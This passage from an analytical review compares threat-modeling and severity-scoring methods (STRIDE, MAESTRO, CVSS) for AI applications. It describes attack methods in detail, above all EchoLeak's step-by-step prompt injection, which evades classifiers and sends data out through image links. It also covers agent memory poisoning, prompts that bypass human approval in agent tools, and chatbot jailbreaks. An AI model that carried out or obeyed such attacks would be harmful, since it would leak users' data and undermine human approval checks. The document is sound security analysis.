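The developers used about 1,200 computer-generated records of diagrams and their threats to fine-tune the vision-language models, keeping a third back for validation and testing. They evaluated the models by plotting the error on training and validation data and by comparing answers from before and after fine-tuning. The plots showed signs of overfitting, meaning that a model had partly memorised its examples. In a sample diagram, Llama-Vision found only prompt injection before fine-tuning, and also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation afterwards.

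This shows that the models learned to produce the kind of answer in their training data. The evaluation doesn't report how many threats were found and missed across the test diagrams, or include a run with STRIDE's ordinary six categories, so it can't show whether the extra category helped.

### MAESTRO: layers, memory and drifting goals

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed MAESTRO on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He considers STRIDE a good starting point but thinks it needs many additions for agents, which behave unpredictably, learn and interact with one another. MAESTRO has seven layers. From bottom to top, they are the foundation model, data, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security, and the "ecosystem" of agents and users.

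Many of the threats on Huang's lists are familiar from STRIDE, such as impersonation and repudiation in the ecosystem layer and denial of service in four different layers. The layers mostly describe where an attack happens and STRIDE describes what it does, so a team can use both, as Bishop Fox expects teams to do in practice. Bishop Fox's warning that agents have no fixed role is less of a problem for STRIDE-per-element than it sounds, because a team that draws the agent as a process already considers all six categories. It is harder to decide how far each of the other components should trust the agent.

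Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) make a stronger criticism in *Securing Agentic AI*. They argue that STRIDE treats architectures as static, so it can't deal with threats that develop as an agent runs, such as memory poisoning and drifting goals. They built an agent that monitors a computer network, used MAESTRO to list ten threats to it, and tested two of them.

For resource exhaustion, the researchers replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets per second. This increased the time between the agent's dashboard updates from the normal 7 or 8 seconds to more than 13. For knowledge base poisoning, they edited the agent's history file by hand, adding 20 false records of severe attacks. The module that decides how long to record traffic then chose much longer periods, when it might otherwise have chosen 34 seconds. The resulting files were so large that they slowed the detection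 of real attacks.

Both results fit STRIDE easily. The flood of traffic is denial of service, and the false records are tampering that leads to denial of service. A STRIDE-per-element analysis considers both categories for every data store, so a team that had included the history file in its data flow diagram would have had reason to ask who could write to it.

The criticism of STRIDE is stronger if the attacker can't access the file. Someone might instead send network traffic that leads the agent to write the false records itself, and the damage might come days later. A data-flow diagram shows data moving between the agent and its memory in both directions, but it doesn't show that a harmless-looking entry may change a later decision. An analyst can still find this threat by treating everything the agent writes as untrusted, though the diagram gives little help. Zambare and colleagues did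 not test this version of the attack.

They also did not test drifting goals. Their example is an agent that comes to favour network performance over security after ambiguous feedback. This is again tampering if an attacker shaped the feedback, but otherwise there is no attack for STRIDE to classify.

The ten threats also have risk scores, calculated by multiplying likelihood, impact and exploitability, each rated from 1 to 3. By these scores, the most serious threat to the agent is resource exhaustion, which has the maximum of 27 and which STRIDE has always included. Goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning share the lowest score, 9. But the scores are rough. Zambare and colleagues rate knowledge base poisoning as hard to exploit, yet describe their own test of it as a "low-effort, high-impact attack". Their two tables of layers also disagree about supply chain compromise, which one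 puts mainly in the security layer and the other in the data layer.

### Where the reply about causes and effects works

| Proposed item | Source | Closest STRIDE category | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels in training data | STRIDE-AI (Mauri and Damiani) | Tampering | Good |
| False entries in an agent's memory | MAESTRO | Tampering, then denial of service | Good |
| Unsafe tool invocation | ASTRIDE | Elevation of privilege | Good, if the attacker had no right to use the tool |
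| Biased data that its owner publishes to spoil rivals' models | STRIDE-AI (Mauri and Damiani) | Tampering | Poor, since owners may change their own data |
| Trading agents that collude to move prices | MAESTRO | None | Poor, since each agent may stay within its permissions |
| Goals that drift without an attacker | MAESTRO | None | Outside STRIDE |

Biased data is a difficulty for both sides. In this attack, a company releases skewed data, hoping competitors will train on it and end up with worse products. The company hasn't broken into anything or altered a file without permission. Mauri and Damiani include this attack, but they don't list integrity as a property of raw data, so even their redefined scheme doesn't classify it as tampering.

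Even when an attack on an AI system fits an existing STRIDE category, this may be a weaker argument for leaving STRIDE unchanged than its defenders want. "Tampering" covers a changed price in a web shop, a flipped training label and a false memory. These need different defences, so an analyst needs to know the cause as well as the effect.

That doesn't require new categories, because a team can record the two separately. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts 507 kinds of attack on language models, drawn from 932 papers, into a grid of targets and techniques based partly on STRIDE. The grid showed that none of the six benchmarks the researchers checked tests for service disruption, a gap that a list of techniques might have hidden. The healthcare assistant's analysts divided the work similarly. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) sorts the causes they took from attack catalogues into conventional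 attacks, attacks on the trained model and attacks through conversation.

Ordinary STRIDE can also be the starting point for an AI-specific list. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* uses it to derive five categories of weakness in the software that runs agents, on the grounds that a list made by intuition might have gaps or overlapping categories.

### Do the extended schemes find more threats?

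No controlled comparison appears to show that analysts find more threats in an AI system with an extended scheme than with plain STRIDE. Researchers know how to run such an experiment. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), which did not concern AI, participants drew diagrams of a home monitoring system. One group then examined each element, and the other examined each interaction between elements. The researchers compared each group's reported threats with a prepared list of correct answers.

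The prepared list matters because a longer list of threats isn't necessarily better. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared a team using STRIDE with a team using an extended version, eSTRIDE, on a problem from the car industry. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. But 15 of the STRIDE team's entries had too little information to assess, which left it with 12 correct threats against the eSTRIDE team's 13.

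Studies of threat modeling for AI systems have mostly lacked a comparison group. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, point out that Mauri and Damiani evaluated STRIDE-AI on a single use case without any users. They recruited users to test their own tool, ThreatFinderAI, which suggests threats from catalogues of attacks on AI. Four experts identified 44 threats to a healthcare platform. Seven people with no security background then used the tool on the same platform, and four of them found all the relevant threats.

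This is encouraging for catalogues, but the tool's list of 96 threats already contained everything the experts had found, so participants only had to recognise the right answers, which is easier than thinking of them. Nobody did the exercise with plain STRIDE for comparison. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods on a small company's software and got results that favoured the AI catalogues, but they applied all three methods themselves instead of using separate groups of analysts.

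In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison, though they automated the STRIDE analysis. They used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay for things. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five versions of the system, and checked how many of the 48 threats the tool found.

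| Family of threats | Total | Found fully or partly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading an agent about what the user wants | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Faking or misusing someone's authority | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Compromised suppliers and sources of trust | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Reused or inconsistent transaction data | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Missing evidence and hidden responsibility | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 48 | 32 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT produced 124 entries, and every one matched a threat on the MAESTRO list, which also had 16 threats with no match. MAESTRO's apparent lead may partly reflect the setup, because its list was also the answer key. A team of researchers had compiled that list with care, while the STRIDE side was one automated run per version. A language model judged the matches, and Aviv and colleagues checked its positive verdicts by hand but not its negative ones, so some of the 16 may not be real misses.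 However, two outside annotators confirmed that all 16 were valid threats and different from those that STRIDE-GPT had found. Aviv and colleagues had also considered ASTRIDE and the 2026 version of STRIDE-AI, but found no public materials with which to reproduce either analysis.

STRIDE-GPT's misses don't suggest that STRIDE lacks a category. If STRIDE lacked one, STRIDE-GPT should have done worst on threats peculiar to AI, such as text that misleads an agent, but it found six of those ten. It did worst on threats involving missing evidence and hidden responsibility, where it missed four of seven. The attacker's main goal in those threats is repudiation, which has been a STRIDE category since 1999.

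## The case that CVSS can score attacks on AI applications

An analyst can score an attack with CVSS if it exploits a fixable flaw in a product and does measurable damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many attacks on language models meet these conditions when the analyst considers the whole application. A model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is hard to score by itself, because it can't open a mailbox or send anything. An email assistant that follows those instructions and sends private data outside the company is easier to score, because analysts have scored data leaks from ordinary software for two decades.

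### Why the flaw may belong to the application

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* is the fullest statement of this view. Its argument is about CVE records, but it also matters for CVSS because most published CVSS scores are attached to a CVE record.

Under the CVE programme's rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a model's weights rarely have such a weakness, because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it and an application uses it. It thinks CVE records proposed for models usually describe a bug in the surrounding software, a supply chain problem such as a tampered download, or a statistical property common to all such models, like memorising some of their training data.

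NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, where an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through a long series of yes-or-no queries. The database returns the correct result for each query. The flaw is in the website that let a stranger send raw queries to the database, so the website gets the CVE record. In the same way, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is working as its developers intended, and the application should have controlled who could send the prompt or what could happen afterwards.

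NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model a CVE record:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE number would help users to find and fix it?

It argues that the answer to both is almost always no. A record that a certain model is open to adversarial inputs would not distinguish it from any other model, and users would have no patch to install.

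NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights that an attacker has poisoned. A backdoor planted during training produces a specific file that misbehaves in a reproducible way, and a CVE number would help people check whether they have that file. Even here, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and models come from will often work better. Malicious code that runs when a program opens a model file is not an exception, because the fault is in the file format or the framework, and converting the model to a safer format removes the problem.

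The argument is strongest on who can fix what. A company that runs an email assistant can quickly restrict the assistant's tools, but it can't retrain someone else's model. The argument explains less well why the attacks work. A website's developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's input separately from the command, but language models have no equally dependable safeguard. Fixing one application may therefore leave the weakness in the next one built on the same model.

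### The CVE programme's draft playbook

The CVE programme seems to take the same view. Its AI working group planned to review the first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal to tag AI-related records on 12 May 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). The draft had reached the programme's board by 1 October. The board's minutes describe it as guidance for organisations that release AI products on when a flaw should get a CVE number (CVE Board, 2025). It concentrates on prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files. The working group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

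Board members wanted precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. They also discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post, and broadly supported adding case studies to the CVE website.

The programme doesn't appear to have published the playbook by early December 2026. More than 700 people registered for its online forum on AI in July, but the forum was about using AI to find flaws in software (CVE Program, 2026). Organisations that issue CVE numbers still have to decide for themselves how the general rules apply to prompt injection.

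### How EchoLeak worked

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a good test of the argument because it was a prompt injection attack on a widely used product and two organisations have scored it. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June. The outline below follows Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025).

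1. The attacker emails an employee of a company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has classifiers that try to detect prompt injection, so the attacker words the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentions AI or Copilot.
2. The email contains sections on subjects that employees are likely to ask about, such as leave of absence, and repeats the instructions in each. This makes it more likely that Copilot will retrieve the email when it looks for material to answer a question.
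3. The employee asks Copilot an innocent question. Copilot retrieves the email, and the model follows the instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the text it has been given.
4. The model puts this information into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot filtered out images with outside addresses if they were in the usual format, but its developers had overlooked a less common one.
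5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A security policy blocked images from untrusted sites but allowed those from Microsoft Teams, and a Teams address forwarded the request to the attacker's server, along with the stolen information.

The email could also tell its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so that Copilot wouldn't cite it as a source.

NVIDIA's argument fits this attack well. The last two steps used an incomplete filter and a web address that would forward a request anywhere. Both are familiar faults in web applications, and Microsoft could repair them without changing the model. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the repair reached every customer without anyone installing an update. But these repairs don't deal with step 3. Willison says prompt injection in general happens because language models can't take account of where each piece of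 text came from, and an attacker who finds another way to send data out can exploit this weakness again.

### The CVSS 3.1 equations

Version 3.1 gives each metric value a numerical weight.

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.50 if Scope is Changed) |
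| User Interaction | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The analyst, or more often a web page, then makes four calculations:

1. Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction.
2. ISS, the impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability).
3. Impact = 6.42 × ISS if Scope is Unchanged. If Scope is Changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵.
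4. Base score = Impact + Exploitability if Scope is Unchanged, or 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) if it is Changed. The maximum is 10, and FIRST rounds up to the next tenth. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

Damage of one kind adds less to ISS when another kind is present, because the formula multiplies the undamaged shares together. Raising Integrity from None to Low adds 0.22 to ISS when Confidentiality and Availability are both None, but about 0.10 when Confidentiality is High and Availability is None.

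### EchoLeak's two scores

GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes scores from both Microsoft and NIST's analysts at the NVD. Both chose the exploitability values that describe the easiest attack: Network for Attack Vector, Low for Attack Complexity, and None for Privileges Required and User Interaction. Both also chose High for Confidentiality and None for Availability. Microsoft chose Changed for Scope and Low for Integrity, which gives 9.3, or Critical. NIST's analysts chose Unchanged for Scope and None for Integrity, which gives 7.5, or High.

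The exploitability figure is therefore the same for both:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

For Microsoft's vector, the remaining steps are:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
- Impact = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368¹⁵ = 4.717
- Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

For NIST's vector, they are:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
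- Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

The whole gap of 1.8 points therefore comes from Scope and Integrity. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NIST) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points and Integrity for 0.7. The database entry has no explanation from either side, but both choices are defensible.

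Copilot read the employee's emails and files with the employee's permissions, and Microsoft 365 controls all of them. If that makes Microsoft 365 a single security authority, Scope is Unchanged. But the mailbox and files exist independently of Copilot, unlike a database that belongs to a single application. An analyst who treats Copilot as a separate component would choose Changed.

The disagreement over Integrity depends on whether an attacker steering an assistant's answer counts as damage. The email made Copilot add an image the employee hadn't asked for, and could make it conceal a source. Microsoft may have regarded that as a limited loss of integrity. NIST's value is also reasonable if Integrity covers only stored data, since the attack, as Willison describes it, altered no email or file.

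Microsoft's score is the higher one, so the company was probably not playing down a flaw in its own product. Microsoft also supplied optional temporal values, which record that there was no proven exploit code and that an official fix existed. These multiply the base score of 9.3 by 0.91 and 0.95, which lowers it to 8.1. People who quote the 9.3 leave out this adjustment.

### Did the employee take part?

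Both organisations chose None for User Interaction. Under a literal reading of the metric, the right value is Required, because the metric covers any action by somebody other than the attacker, and the attack can't work until the employee asks Copilot a question. "Zero-click" is still accurate, because the browser loads the image by itself and nobody has to open the email or follow a link.

The argument for scoring User Interaction as None is that the employee does nothing unusual. People who have Copilot ask it questions all day, so an attacker can send the email and wait. An analyst might compare this to a flaw in a program that scans incoming mail, where normal business activity wouldn't count as user interaction. The comparison isn't exact, since the mail scanner runs even when no employees are at work.

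If User Interaction is set to Required, the exploitability subscore falls from 3.887 to 2.835. Microsoft's score would drop from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.2 (High), and NIST's from 7.5 (High) to 6.5 (Medium). This debatable setting therefore matters about as much as the choice of Scope.

Version 4.0 handles the problem better. Its Passive value for user interaction covers a victim who uses the system as usual, as the employee did. It also drops the Scope metric, but the analyst still has to decide where Copilot ends. If Copilot, the mailbox and the files count as one vulnerable system, the vector would be AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N. If the mailbox and files count as subsequent systems, the High rating for the stolen emails moves to SC, the confidentiality metric for those systems. Analysts can still disagree about that boundary, but readers can now see from the vector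 where the analyst thought the damage occurred.

Version 4.0 makes Attack Complexity harder to score, because it now depends on whether the attacker has to get past defences. EchoLeak got past an injection classifier, an image filter and a browser security policy, which might justify High even though none of the three was hard to evade. An analyst who prefers Low can argue that the gaps in the filter and the policy were the vulnerability itself, and that rewording an email to evade the classifier is not a serious obstacle.

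### Scorers also disagree about ordinary software

EchoLeak's two scores are poor evidence that CVSS fails for AI in particular. The vendor and NIST also disagreed about Scope for the JetBrains flaw described earlier, which doesn't involve prompt injection. They disagreed about Attack Complexity too, but those two differences moved the score in opposite directions, whereas both of Microsoft's choices for EchoLeak raised it. Scope had a bad reputation long before Copilot existed, and FIRST removed it from version 4.0 partly because vendors applied it inconsistently.

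The question about User Interaction isn't specific to AI either, since version 4.0 refined that metric for all software. The disagreement over Integrity has more to do with AI, since ordinary software rarely produces a freely worded answer that an attacker can steer without changing any stored data. But one flaw with two scores can't show whether analysts disagree more about AI than about other software. To find out, someone would have to give the same analysts both AI flaws and ordinary ones and compare how much their vectors differ on each kind.

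Since April 2026, NIST has added its own analysis only to vulnerability records it treats as priorities, so many AI flaws now have just one published score.

### Scores for 25 prompt injection records

Since 2024, MITRE's CWE catalogue has included CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers applications that build prompts in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing outside text from the developer's instructions. In mid-November 2026, a listing for the entry showed 29 CVE records that referred to it, up from 19 in October.

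The next two tables, one for each version of CVSS, cover the 25 records with full public vectors. Each column holds one metric, and records with identical vectors share a row. N means Network in the AV column and None elsewhere, and L means Local in the AV column and Low elsewhere. H means High, R Required, U Unchanged and C Changed.

| Product and CVE number (version 3.1) | AV | AC | PR | UI | S | C | I | A | Score |
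|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Calculate Server (2026-44717) | N | L | N | N | U | H | H | H | 9.8 |
| Context7 (2026-75130) | N | L | L | R | C | H | H | H | 9.0 |
| Vibe-Trading (2026-114107), LangAlpha (2026-109440), MoviePilot (2026-77931) | N | L | N | R | U | H | H | H | 8.8 |
| Strands Agents Tools, Python tool (2026-78379) | N | H | N | N | U | H | H | H | 8.1 |
| Lavish (2026-102344) | N | L | N | R | U | H | H | N | 8.1 |
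| GitLab (2026-96893) | N | L | L | R | U | H | H | N | 7.3 |
| nnU-Net (2026-44246) | N | L | N | N | C | L | L | N | 7.2 |
| Strands Agents Tools, environment tool (2026-115415) | N | L | N | R | U | H | N | N | 6.5 |
| Salesforce Anypoint Code Builder (2025-10875), Agentforce Vibes (2025-64320) | N | L | N | N | U | L | L | N | 6.5 |
| GitLab (2024-3303) | N | H | L | R | U | H | H | N | 6.4 |
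| DeepSeek-Reasonix (2026-123653) | N | L | N | R | U | L | L | L | 6.3 |
| Microsoft Edge for iOS (2026-70331) | N | L | N | R | U | L | L | N | 5.4 |
| Salesforce Anypoint Code Builder (2025-64318), Agentforce Vibes (2025-64321) | N | L | N | N | U | N | L | N | 5.3 |
| OpsTree REMS (2026-126767), HCL AION (2026-21832) | N | L | L | N | U | L | N | N | 4.3 |
| Vikunja veans (2026-123498) | N | H | L | R | U | L | L | N | 3.7 |

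In the version 4.0 table, P means Present under AT (Attack Requirements). Under UI (User Interaction), P means Passive and A means Active. VC, VI and VA rate the damage to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Product (version 4.0) | AV | AC | AT | PR | UI | VC | VI | VA | Damage to subsequent systems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents Tools, Python tool | N | L | P | N | N | H | H | H | None | 9.2 |
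| Vibe-Trading, LangAlpha, MoviePilot | N | L | N | N | P | H | H | H | None | 8.7 |
| Millie chatbot (2026-4399) | N | L | N | N | N | H | N | N | None | 8.7 |
| Johnson Controls EasyIO Neo (2026-106020) | L | L | N | H | P | H | H | H | All three High | 8.6 |
| Eclipse Theia (2026-46580 and 2026-44688) | L | L | N | N | A | H | H | H | None | 8.4 |
| Context7 | N | L | N | L | P | N | N | N | All three High | 6.4 |
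| Strands Agents Tools, environment tool | N | L | P | N | A | H | N | N | None | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | N | L | N | N | P | L | L | L | None | 5.3 |
| OpsTree REMS | N | L | N | L | N | L | N | N | None | 5.3 |
| Windsurf (2025-36730) | L | L | N | N | A | L | L | L | None | 4.6 |
| Vikunja veans | N | H | P | L | P | L | L | N | None | 2.1 |

Twenty of the records have a CVSS 3.1 score, from 3.7 to 9.8, with a median of 6.5. Fourteen have a CVSS 4.0 score, from 2.1 to 9.2, with a median of 8.4. The two groups contain mostly different flaws, so the medians don't show that version 4.0 scores flaws higher. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists three other records with scores between 7.5 and 8.7 but only partial vectors.

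| Metric | Commonest value | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | 21 of 25 |
| Attack Complexity | Low | 22 of 25 |
| Privileges Required | None | 18 of 25 |
| User Interaction | Some interaction needed | 15 of 25 |
| Scope (version 3.1 only) | Unchanged | 18 of 20 |
| Confidentiality | High | 14 of 25 |
| Integrity | High | 12 of 25 |
| Availability | None | 14 of 25 |

The spread of scores supports the case for CVSS. A flaw that lets a web page run commands on someone's server scores 8.8, and one that reveals a chatbot's hidden instructions to a logged-in user scores 4.3, which is the order most people would put them in. If every prompt injection flaw scored about 9, the scores would be useless for deciding what to fix first.

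However, the list has gaps, such as EchoLeak, which Microsoft filed under CWE-74, a broader entry for injection flaws. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) instead used AI agents to sort CVE records into three groups: records unrelated to AI, AI supply chain flaws, and adversarial attacks on AI. More importantly, any collection of CVE records includes only attacks that somebody judged to be vulnerabilities, so it can't show how well CVSS would score the rest.

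Several records support NVIDIA's view that the flaw is in the application. Strands Agents Tools is Amazon's library of tools for AI agents. Its Python tool asks a person for approval before it runs code, but a crafted prompt could make the agent call it through another tool with the approval step switched off. Amazon fixed this in a new version of the library. MCP Calculate Server, which has the highest score of all, ran as code any input it received as a mathematical expression. This is an ordinary code injection flaw and would be just as serious without a language model. The Johnson Controls record describes a program that an attacker can make load the wrong file, so its place on this list is puzzling.

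Other evidence suggests that the model matters too. The Windsurf record specifies both the version of the coding tool and the model, SWE-1, so the flaw may depend partly on which model the user selects. CWE-1427 lists training as a stage at which a developer can introduce the weakness.

EchoLeak's User Interaction value of None also differs from the values for similar flaws. Vibe-Trading, LangAlpha and MoviePilot are agents that an attacker can hijack through a web page or other content they read for a user. Their flaws all have Required in version 3.1 and Passive in version 4.0. One security company, VulnCheck, scored all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent scores would be. The nnU-Net flaw does merit None, because its agent starts automatically whenever a stranger files a bug report.

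Amazon has been less consistent. In August 2026 it published two flaws in Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt bypass human approval. The CVSS 4.0 vector for the Python tool's flaw lists no user interaction and scores 9.2, while vuln.today lists Active user interaction and a score of 7.5 for the shell tool's flaw. The difference may come from who is assumed to enter the prompt. An attacker who can type to the agent directly doesn't need anyone's help, but one who has to get text to someone else's agent does.

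Seven of the nine records with scores in both versions stay in the same severity band. The biggest change is for Context7, a service that supplies software documentation to coding agents. An attacker could plant malicious text in its feature for custom AI instructions. A programmer's agent would receive that text when it routinely requested documentation, and could then steal passwords or delete files. VulnCheck rated the damage to Context7 as None and the damage to the programmer's machine as High. The flaw scores 9.0 (Critical) in version 3.1 but only 6.4 (Medium) in version 4.0. An analyst who scored EchoLeak the same way, with all the damage in subsequent systems, might get a much lower score than Microsoft's.

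The record for the Millie chatbot is the hardest to reconcile with CVSS. A user could word questions so that the bot ignored its restrictions, answered on forbidden subjects and did unrelated work at its owner's expense. For CWE's record, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE rated the damage as High for confidentiality and None for integrity. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) shows a second vector, added in April 2026, with those two ratings reversed. That vector scores 7.5 in version 3.1, and INCIBE's ratings would too, because the two kinds of damage have the same weights. The scorers could therefore get the same number while disagreeing about what the attacker had harmed.

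## The case for AI-specific severity scales

Analysts can give many attacks on AI systems a CVSS score, but the score may be a poor guide to what to fix first. Critics argue that the CVSS metric values hardly differ from one attack on a language model to the next, and that CVSS omits what makes some AI systems more dangerous than others, such as an agent's freedom to act without approval. OWASP has a formula that raises a flaw's CVSS score according to what the agent can do, and Microsoft grades AI flaws with its own table, which requires no calculation.

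### Scores for 56 attacks

The main quantitative evidence against CVSS comes from Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They took 56 attacks on language models from research papers, eight of each of seven types, and rated every attack on four scales:

- CVSS, in version 3.
- DREAD, the method that Mauri and Damiani used, whose five scores are for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
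- OWASP Risk Rating, an older method for web applications, which multiplies likelihood by impact. Mansour Bahar and Wazan used 15 factors, including the attacker's skill and the harm to the victim's reputation.
- SSVC, a decision tree from Carnegie Mellon University. It produces no number, but tells a software supplier how soon to fix a flaw, from Defer to Immediate.

Rating everything by hand might have taken months or years, so the researchers used three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged their answers.

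They then measured how much each metric varied among the eight attacks of a type, since a metric that never varies can't help rank them. For CVSS they used entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of attacks with a given value. Entropy is 0 if all eight attacks have the same value, 1 if they split evenly between two values, and at most about 1.6 for a metric with three values.

The entropies below follow from the published vectors. Availability is missing because all 56 attacks have None.

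| Type of attack | Attack Vector | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | User Interaction | Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak using the model's internals (white-box) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak using only queries (black-box) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0 |
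| Evasion (adversarial examples) | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extraction of training data or prompts | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference about training data | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| All 56 attacks together | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

Attack Complexity is the only CVSS metric that varies within every attack type, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan consider it the only one that suits these attacks. The 56 attacks share 18 CVSS vectors, and all 16 extraction and inference attacks have one of the same two.

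For DREAD, the researchers used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| DREAD factor | Variation within a type |
|---|---|
| Damage | 5% to 13% |
| Reproducibility | 7% to 18% |
| Exploitability | 9% to 14% |
| Affected users | 7% to 12% |
| Discoverability | 6% to 13% |

The highest published variation in reproducibility scores is 21%, for prompt injection, but this seems to be a mistake. The eight scores have a standard deviation of 1.17 rather than the published 1.66, so the variation is about 15%.

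OWASP Risk Rating gave mixed results. Among the prompt injection attacks, scores for the attacker's motivation varied by only 4%, but those for loss of confidentiality varied by about a quarter. Dividing by a very low mean makes some small differences look big. For example, scores for loss of integrity from black-box jailbreaks varied by around half, although every score was 1, 2 or 3 out of 10.

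SSVC did worst at setting priorities. It put 47 of the 56 attacks in the Immediate group, 8 in Scheduled and 1 in Defer, so a supplier that followed it would have to address most of them immediately.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing scales are inadequate for attacks on language models. They recommend new metrics for harms such as misinformation and lost trust, metrics that account for the target model and its training data, and a measure of how often an attack succeeds. They also recommend more levels for metrics such as Attack Complexity.

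### Where the low variation comes from

The low entropies partly reflect how the researchers grouped the attacks. All eight evasion attacks alter an input so that a model misreads it, so CVSS reasonably rates all eight as damaging only integrity. The ratings vary much more across all 56 attacks. Confidentiality, for example, has an entropy of 0 within six of the seven types but 1.41 overall, because it is rated None for evasion, Low for jailbreaks and High for extraction. CVSS separates the types quite well but is worse at distinguishing similar attacks.

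Another cause is that the researchers scored techniques from papers, not particular products. The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the application can read and do, which a paper about a technique may not specify. The 20 real prompt injection flaws with CVSS 3.1 vectors in CWE's entry can be used for comparison.

| Metric | Entropy for 8 techniques from papers | Entropy for 20 flaws in products |
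|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 0 | 0 |
| Attack Complexity | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Privileges Required | 0 | 0.88 |
| User Interaction | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Scope | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Confidentiality | 0.54 | 1.36 |
| Integrity | 0 | 1.46 |
| Availability | 0 | 1.14 |

All three damage metrics vary far more for the real flaws, which range from a leaked prompt to full control of a server. Some of this variation may come from disagreement between the organisations that scored them, but the flaws themselves clearly differ. EchoLeak, which used indirect prompt injection against Copilot, scored higher than the technique itself. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's models gave the technique a score of 5.9, with Low damage to confidentiality. Microsoft and NIST both rated that damage High for EchoLeak and gave it scores of 9.3 and 7.5 respectively.

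The rating process is also a problem, because averaging three answers pulls scores towards the middle and the human reviewers sometimes steered the models. GPT-4o at first rated white-box jailbreaks as harming only confidentiality. It changed its answer after the reviewers asked whether the attacks target integrity "given that they involve manipulation of gradients and embeddings". All eight attacks were eventually rated High for Integrity. The question was leading, and its reasoning was doubtful, since an attacker may use gradients only to choose better words for a prompt, without altering the model.

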